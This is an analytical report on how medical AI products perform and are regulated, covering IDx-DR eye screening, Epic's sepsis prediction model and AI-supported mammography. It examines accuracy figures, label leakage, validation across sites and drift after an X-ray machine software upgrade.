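IDx-DR can diagnose a patient from eye photographs without a clinician looking at them, whereas a doctor who consults a medical chatbot can ignore its advice. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it therefore specified who could take the test, which camera to use, and what the software could report. The product is now called LumineticsCore. Its manufacturer says more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians.

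### From the camera to a diagnosis

The FDA relied on the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, which enrolled participants at primary care practices between January and July 2017. The system achieved a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% using a multi-step procedure. An operator photographs each eye twice, centring one picture on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The software checks the focus, exposure and field of view. If the pictures fail, the operator has up to three attempts, then widens the pupils with eye drops, waits up to half an hour and has three more.

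Once the pictures pass, separate detectors search them for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding, and fatty deposits called exudates. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single yes or no.

Of the 852 participants with a complete reference grading, 819 (96%) had usable pictures. About 65% of participants got them at the first attempt, and nearly a quarter needed the drops. The 33 without usable pictures got no diagnosis, and 10 of them had more than mild retinopathy. The FDA requires clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result. If the practices had referred all 33, along with the 238 people the software flagged, they would have sent 271 of the 852 to an eye specialist, almost a third. Of those 271, 183 had more than mild retinopathy.

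The reading centre also had cross-sectional scans, which revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants. Human graders working from photographs found it in only 6 of them, while IDx-DR flagged 16. The software may have flagged some of the 16 for other damage, since its output does not identify which lesion triggered the result. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as defined by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough, but the software probably detects this disease at least as well as an ordinary examination does.

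### The terms of the authorisation

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary. The agency limited the test to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

The FDA (2018) also listed people who should not have the test. It repeated the trial's exclusions, which covered symptoms such as floaters, certain retinal diseases, and previous laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. It added pregnant women because retinopathy can worsen very quickly in pregnancy.

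The clinic's staff have to apply most of these rules. The analysis uses only the photographs, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, which reproduces the documents for a 2022 update. The software can reject a blurred picture, but a sharp one doesn't show whether the patient is pregnant or has reported floaters, so the software will return a diagnosis for that patient as it would for any other.

The FDA's announcement gives two permitted results, "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". The 2022 documents word the second as "not detected" and list a third output for insufficient image quality.

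Because IDx-DR was a new kind of device, the FDA also set special controls, which are rules for every product of the same type. The agency published them as a regulation in FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022). A manufacturer has to:

- describe its algorithms fully, explain how camera hardware affects them, and plan for software failures and security problems;
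- test the device under the expected conditions of use, report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values with confidence intervals, and measure how results vary with the operator and the camera;
- avoid treating several images of one patient as independent cases without good reason;
- provide training in taking and processing good images, and test whether the training works;
- write a protocol that defines how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
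- describe the trial's patients and setting in the labelling, and warn against screening for any condition outside the indicated uses.

For IDx-DR, the training was the four-hour course from the trial. The company tested how much results varied by having three operators use two NW400 cameras to examine 24 people ten times each. The diagnoses all agreed for 23 of the 24. This is good evidence that changing the operator makes little difference, but it doesn't support using a different camera model, because both cameras were NW400s.

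The protocol for changes has already affected how the FDA reviews updates. In 2021 the agency cleared one without new clinical data, according to Innolitics. The 2022 update replaced the part of the software that judges image quality, and the company tested it on stored pictures from the 2017 trial. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed, while the share of participants who received a diagnosis fell from 96.4% to 95.2%.

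During the trial, operators stopped taking pictures once the old quality check accepted them, so the stored pictures used in that test favoured the old check. The test also could not measure how operators would respond to feedback from the new check, which the company tested separately in simulated use. The update may well be sound, but its accuracy figures come from the same patients as the original version's, so they add no evidence about new patients.

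### A negative result for a patient with another disease

A photograph of the retina can show more than diabetic damage. The graders noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 participants. They noted drusen (small deposits) or wasting of the retina's pigment layer, both possible signs of macular degeneration, in 26 participants.

IDx-DR has no output for either disease. Someone with glaucoma but no retinopathy should get the same negative result as someone with healthy eyes, with advice to return in 12 months. In the trial, 6 of the 11 people with enlarged cups and 13 of the 26 with drusen or pigment loss got that result. The software flagged the others for retinopathy, which some of them may also have had. If they were referred, a specialist might have noticed the other disease by chance.

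Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that a third of people with enlarged cups have some form of glaucoma, so about 2 of the 819 participants might have had it and gone without a referral. They treat these figures only as observations because, they say, the confidence intervals include 0%. That seems wrong for the drusen group, since a standard confidence interval for 13 out of 819 runs from about 0.9% to 2.7%. It is unknown how many of the 13 needed treatment.

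The FDA dealt with the problem through warnings. According to the decision summary, "Patients should not rely on IDx-DR for detection of any other disease", and people with diabetes should see an eye care provider about glaucoma. In assessing the risks, the agency also assumed that patients would keep seeing an eye doctor as usual, so some of those whose retinopathy the system missed would be checked again.

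But the same agency said in its announcement that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, and gave this as a reason to welcome the device. It recommended complete eye examinations only at 40 and 60, or when symptoms appear. A patient could follow that advice, get a negative retinopathy result every year, and still go nearly twenty years between examinations for glaucoma.

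The FDA's other safeguard against missed retinopathy is repeat screening, which helps because the software is more likely to catch the disease as it gets worse. The ten-times-each experiment suggests that another photograph of an unchanged eye will usually produce the same miss. But more than mild retinopathy starts at level 35 of the grading scale, and the software caught every participant at level 43 or above. Someone with a missed moderate case therefore has a good chance of a referral later if they come back. Glaucoma, by contrast, can worsen for years without the software ever referring the patient.

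### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Google developed a similar system and took it to Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that results could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle return them in under ten minutes, and it had identified retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests.

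In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. Many nurses welcomed it. Most felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity, and some hoped the software would help them convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

Nurses often took the photographs in poor light and saw dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

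These results are consistent with the earlier accuracy figure, which covered only images that the software graded. They also don't show that Google's software rejected images much more readily than IDx-DR. In the American trial, more than a third of participants also lacked usable pictures after the first attempt. Trained operators with eye drops and time for up to six attempts reduced that to 4%. A clinic that buys IDx-DR and allows each patient five minutes should not expect a usable result from 96% of them.

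Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the Google team responded by having eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of sending every such patient to an ophthalmologist as the original protocol required. The FDA's conditions for IDx-DR still require a retest or a referral. This is safer when nobody at the clinic can read the image, but harder on patients when the nearest specialist is a day's travel away.

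A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), then measured the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Regional retina specialists who read the same images had a lower sensitivity, 84.8%, and almost the same specificity.

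So the system's accuracy carried over to Thai clinics, at least for patients who could be photographed, since the study excluded those who could not. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for retinopathy, macular swelling, ungradable images or poor eyesight. If that rate held across a national programme that met the government's goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes each year, specialists would receive about 850,000 referrals annually, so even an accurate system could overload the doctors it was meant to relieve.

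### Seven algorithms on the same veterans

The American and Thai results each describe one product. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms from five companies on the same 311,604 photographs, which came from 23,724 veterans screened in the Seattle or Atlanta area between 2006 and 2018. One of the algorithms had FDA approval. IDx is not among the five companies named in the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*.

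The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% (HealthDay, 2021). On a subset of images that experts had regraded, most of the algorithms did no better than the veterans' service's human graders, though two had higher sensitivity. One algorithm was worse than the humans at detecting proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form of the disease in which new blood vessels grow. In a statement quoted by HCPLive, Aaron Lee said it was "alarming that some of these algorithms are not performing consistently" because clinics somewhere in the world were using them.

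Two features of the study probably made the algorithms look worse than they would in a well-run clinic. Lee and colleagues gave them every image, including poor ones that an operator would normally retake. According to Retina Today, the researchers also counted any retinopathy as a reason for referral, whereas the FDA authorised IDx-DR to find only disease that is more than mild. Software with the higher threshold would correctly ignore mild cases, but the study would count them as missed, which would lower the software's measured sensitivity. If the companies had aimed at different thresholds, this could also explain part of the spread between products.

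It is unlikely to explain missed cases of proliferative disease, which any of these thresholds should include. All seven algorithms were tested on the same images, so a hospital could not have assumed that one product's good trial results applied to a competing product.

The negative predictive values, the shares of negative results that were correct, looked much more reassuring, at 83% to 94%. These values can stay high even when a system misses half of the patients with the disease, because most people who come for screening don't have it. A patient told that nine in ten negative results are correct therefore learns little about how well the software finds disease.

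### New products and a second use for the photograph

The narrow authorisation has become a model for others. In 2022 the FDA cleared a rival system, AEYE-DS, for the same diagnosis in the same kind of patient on the same camera, according to Innolitics. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), published by the makers of AEYE-DS, reports three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients.

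*Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* (2026), a study from outside the United States, reports 100% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity for retinopathy that needs referral, using a system with a portable camera. One nurse with training and experience in ophthalmology took every photograph. The result is relevant to an eye department with such a nurse, but the lower figures from the IDx-DR trial are a better guide for a practice where a receptionist with four hours' training takes the photographs.

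"Real-world" is a loose term in this literature. *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026), a systematic review, includes several tests on stored datasets in its table of studies. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) reports that most of the evidence concerns diagnostic accuracy and that few trials have tested whether patients benefit.

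In November 2026 the FDA cleared Dr Noon CVD, software from the company Mediwhale that draws a different conclusion from the same type of photograph. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which is caused by the build-up of fatty plaque in the arteries (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease*). US federal regulations still place retinal diagnostic software in class II, with special controls (eCFR). A clinic could now submit the same photograph to both IDx-DR and Dr Noon CVD, but a negative result from IDx-DR has no bearing on the risk that Dr Noon CVD estimates.

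### How much a narrow label can do

For retinopathy, the case for a narrow intended use is strong. The FDA limited IDx-DR to the kinds of patient, camera and operator in the trial, and excluded pregnant women, for whom a yearly test would not be frequent enough. Several disappointing results elsewhere came from conditions that such a label rules out, such as poor images that could not be retaken. A clinic that keeps to the label has good reason to expect accuracy close to the trial's, though differences between its patients and those in the trial may affect the results.

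A label controls what the manufacturer may claim, but has less influence on how patients interpret a "negative" result. Many people would reasonably conclude that their eyes are fine and that they can skip the optician this year. The warnings suggest that the FDA foresaw this, but the company's application included no specific information on patients' perspectives. The human-factors testing treated taking four good photographs as the critical task, and neither it nor the accuracy trial examined whether patients understood the result.

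The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefits and harms of screening. If 500 of 1,000 people with diabetes see an eye doctor every year and the other 500 never do, screening the second group would flag about 83 people with more than mild retinopathy, assuming the 19% prevalence among the trial's ordinary recruits. If 100 people in the first group cancelled their yearly examination because of a negative result, about three of them would have retinopathy that the software had missed, and about three would have the visible signs of glaucoma or macular degeneration described above.

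On those numbers the device does far more good than harm, and only a very large number of cancelled appointments would reverse that. However, the 83 people benefit only if they act on the referral, and the figure of 100 cancellations is a guess. The glaucoma count is probably too low, because the trial did not examine anyone for it. The harm would also fall on people who had been looking after their eyes properly before the clinic bought the software.

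Instead of guessing, clinics could follow patients after a negative result and count how many keep their next eye appointment. In England, up to three human graders review the national screening programme's images. *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes* (2025) examined the views of patients and health service staff there ahead of any introduction of AI. It would be even cheaper than following patients to add a sentence to IDx-DR's printed result, after "rescreen in 12 months", saying that the test did not look for glaucoma.

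## A sepsis alert used across hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths. Prompt treatment improves survival, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which sells the record software that many US hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it largely on the company's own evidence. Unlike IDx-DR, which reads an eye photograph when a clinic submits one, the model recalculates a sepsis risk score for every patient in a hospital several times an hour, using records that doctors and nurses are still filling in.

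### The score and the first outside test

Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It uses penalised logistic regression, which weights each input, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the model relies less on chance patterns in its training data. The inputs, taken from the patient's record, include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. One input is antibiotics, which a doctor may have ordered because they suspected sepsis.

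Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at that hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

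At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%. The 843 cases it caught were 12% of the flagged stays, so staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. That figure includes alerts that came any length of time before the sepsis began. If staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one case that began within the next four hours.

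An alert is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before onset or within three hours after it. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the roughly 870 patients whom doctors treated late.

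Epic disputed the study's conclusions and said that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and at a higher one the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at 6. The AUC of 0.63 also does not depend on the threshold.

### How doctors' suspicions got into the score

Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used criteria from Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, pointed out that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss sepsis. A model developed using Epic's definition learns to predict the cases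 that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Even so, the University of Michigan reports that one of the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, since the two sides had measured different things.

The result also depends on which scores a study counts. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order pushes the patient's score past 6 at 12.15 p.m., and at 1 p.m. a blood test shows failing kidneys, so the patient now meets a formal definition of sepsis. If a study counted every score before 1 p.m., the model would appear to have given a 45-minute warning, although the doctor had acted before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because an input reveals the answer the model is supposed to predict.

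Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's performance with three different cut-off times:

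| Scores counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Every row covers the same model, hospital and patients. In the last row, the positive predictive value of 5% is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert before treatment carried almost no information.

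An AUC below 0.5 is odd, but the researchers' scoring method may explain it. They used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, and most had a treatment order before that. A typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so could have had many more chances of a high score.

Early prediction is also hard for any model, because the record contains less data. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop for Epic's model might therefore have happened without leakage. Whatever the cause, Epic's model did not help find patients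 whose sepsis the doctors had not yet suspected.

The first version also gave little warning in emergency departments elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county departments and found a median lead time of zero minutes.

### More alerts with fewer patients

When COVID-19 arrived, the mix of patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

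Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. This could explain a higher share of patients with alerts, but not a higher total. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. The AUC could therefore have looked normal while the number of alerts became unmanageable. Even accurate alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

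### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. The inputs still include medication, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

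Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), who report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. This is good evidence that Epic largely fixed the first version's most serious fault.

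False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's setting.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there to about 42%, though an alert could have given little warning for patients who were already that ill when they arrived.

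Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, for more than five months in 2024 without showing clinicians its scores. They tested it against three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 encounters. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under the CDC's definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under Medicare's (2,366 cases). The choice of definition alone therefore changed the AUC by up to 0.09.

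About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, in whom sepsis is harder to distinguish, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. That figure is more relevant than the overall AUC of 0.89 to a hospital that wants the alert for its wards.

Using only scores from before a blood culture or antibiotic order also made little or no difference in this study. But using only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues still conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not fall significantly, which seems too favourable a summary of the lactate result.

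Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston, ran the new version silently without local retraining, and the evaluation was less favourable. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured an AUC of 0.86 when they gave each of 31,951 stays a single score. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis sets off days earlier, and it relies on the time of onset, which nurses can't know in advance.

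They then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether a high score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert muted a later correct one.

The other two studies reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions with horizons of up to eight or twelve hours. Their models were trained locally, which may explain part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay, so distinguishing new arrivals, who develop sepsis more often, from patients already on their third day did not raise their model's AUCs.

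How early an alert needs to come depends on when doctors would want to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. In the study of four health systems, the median warning before onset was more than 7.0 hours at two of them, but only 4.2 hours at the third and 1.9 hours at the fourth.

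### One validation or many

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is simply "validated", because patients vary between places, measurements vary, and both change over time. All three reasons apply to Epic's model. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they obtain a blood count, which affects how many patients have a usable score in the first hour. The pandemic then changed the mix of patients at hospitals everywhere.

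Van Calster and colleagues write that good results from dozens of hospitals would be reassuring but could not guarantee good results at the next one. They still want more external validation, provided it covers many sites and measures how much performance varies, and they recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model.

Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that external validation has become the deciding test for deployment because researchers rarely carry out the real-world studies that should follow it. They propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and retests it at regular intervals.

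Local retraining strengthens their argument, because each hospital that retrains Epic's model creates a new one that nobody has tested elsewhere. A hospital in Ohio can use the results from Michigan and Emory to estimate the range of performance to expect, but not to predict where its own copy will fall in that range.

However, a local test can repeat a mistake in the original validation. If Michigan had tested the first version on its own patients every year and counted every score until discharge, it would have got an AUC of about 0.87 and kept the alert. A local test therefore needs the right timing as well as the right patients. Multi-site studies are still useful because outside researchers may notice a fault in the method that each hospital would otherwise repeat.

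### Small hospitals and rare cases

An Epic spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya that local validation and customisation were "consistent with guidance Epic provides customers". Hospitals do most of the work of following that guidance. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched the model's inputs to their own records, trained it on about 250,000 encounters, wrote database queries for three definitions of sepsis and checked a sample of patient records by hand. A small rural hospital may have nobody who can do this.

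A hospital may also have too few cases to validate the model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had 102 cases under Sepsis-3 during the study, just enough for one validation. Under Medicare's definition they had 19. At that rate, the two hospitals would need almost two and a half years to reach 100 cases, and one of them alone would need nearly five. By then the patients or the software would probably have changed. If the model caught 11 of the 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 34% to 80%.

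Wong, Currey and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and pooled the findings without sharing patient records. A group of small rural hospitals could do the same. Pooling would produce a more precise average but could hide a hospital where the model performs badly. Even on its own, a small hospital can count its alerts, which requires no diagnoses and would have revealed the surge in 2020.

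### When the alert changes the outcome

Even a large hospital will have trouble measuring an alert's accuracy once staff start responding to it. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and doctors prevent 10 of those cases. The hospital's records will then show 20 true alerts and 80 false ones, so the positive predictive value will appear to be 20% instead of 30%. If doctors prevented more cases, it would appear even lower. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without the intervention.

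An alert can also raise its own measured accuracy. The Sepsis-3 definition, as Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it, counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient will count as a sepsis case that the model predicted. If the doctor had not seen the alert, the same prediction might have counted as a false alarm. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats, so a model's failure to flag them isn't counted as an error.

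Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for signs of this problem. The sepsis rate at the four health systems did not change after the new version went live, and all four had already been using alerts from the first version. That makes a large distortion less likely. But the rate could also have stayed steady because alerts prevented some cases and led staff to record others that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Local retraining adds a further risk, because a hospital's past records may already reflect how its doctors responded to the first version.

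Studies of whether patients benefit avoid some of these difficulties, but few exist. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the first version came into use. They warn that the study relied on billing codes and that greater attention to sepsis may have added milder cases to the count. Including more mild cases would lower the death rate even if the alert saved nobody.

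Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, shows how well it predicts before its own alerts can affect treatment, but not whether the alerts help. Silent running also becomes difficult once staff rely on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that has not yet switched the alert on could introduce it on randomly chosen wards first and compare deaths and antibiotic use there with those on the wards still waiting.

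## Breast screening software and the detection of drift

Breast screening software has had a large randomised trial, which sepsis alerts still mostly lack. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and recall a woman for further tests if the images look suspicious. Radiologists are scarce, so these programmes have a strong reason to let software do some of the reading. A Swedish trial found that software can safely reduce radiologists' workload. Studies elsewhere found that similar products can make serious errors when the X-ray machine changes. A hospital may notice these errors within days or only after several years, depending on the kind of error.

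### A randomised trial of the whole workflow

Researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled women from Sweden's public screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. They randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

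The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. They raised few extra false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

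A higher detection rate does not prove that women benefit, because screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 cases.

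The trial's protocol counted AI-supported reading as no worse if the data ruled out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that AI had reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the confidence interval is also consistent with an increase of up to 18%. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the trial to show that AI was better.

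The rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening round, so finding them early was useful. Some might never have caused symptoms. The trial's sensitivity, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so all of these extra cancers count as successes. The European position paper notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. This is encouraging, but results from the women's later screening rounds would be better evidence.

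Even so, MASAI is stronger than any of the accuracy studies of IDx-DR or Epic's sepsis model. Randomisation made the two groups alike, and the researchers followed the women long enough to count cancers that both the radiologists and the software had missed. Few products have comparable evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found a registered prospective trial for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices on the US market by December 2025.

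The result applies to the version of Transpara in the trial, to a workflow in which a radiologist reads every image, and to a programme that invites most women every 18 months to two years. A clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, has no second reading for the software to replace. In Britain, women wait three years between screenings, which gives a missed cancer more time to grow. A programme that let the software clear low-risk women by itself would remove the safeguard of a radiologist's reading, which every woman in the trial had.

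The scores also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. A new X-ray machine that raised the scores would cause unnecessary double reading. If it lowered them, some mammograms with cancer would go to one reader instead of two, even as the workload figures appeared to improve.

### A machine upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in Aberdeen tested another commercial product, Mia, on 55,916 stored screening examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland. The women had attended between 2016 and 2019, so Mia's results had no effect on their care. All five X-ray machines were the same Hologic model. Some of Mia's training images came from Hologic machines, but nobody had evaluated Mia on this model.

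Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold its maker had set in advance, whereas the radiologists had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but its scores on these machines' images were too high for the threshold.

The maker then used a sample of examinations with known results to choose a threshold for the region. When the researchers applied it, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study on four of the five machines, on different dates. According to information stored with the images, each jump coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% on the old version to 24–39% on the new one, although Mia had not changed. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at the same time, so the staggered dates are good evidence that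 the upgrade was responsible.

The upgrade made little difference to the radiologists. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before it and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. Staff who looked at the images every day might therefore not have noticed that the software's input had changed.

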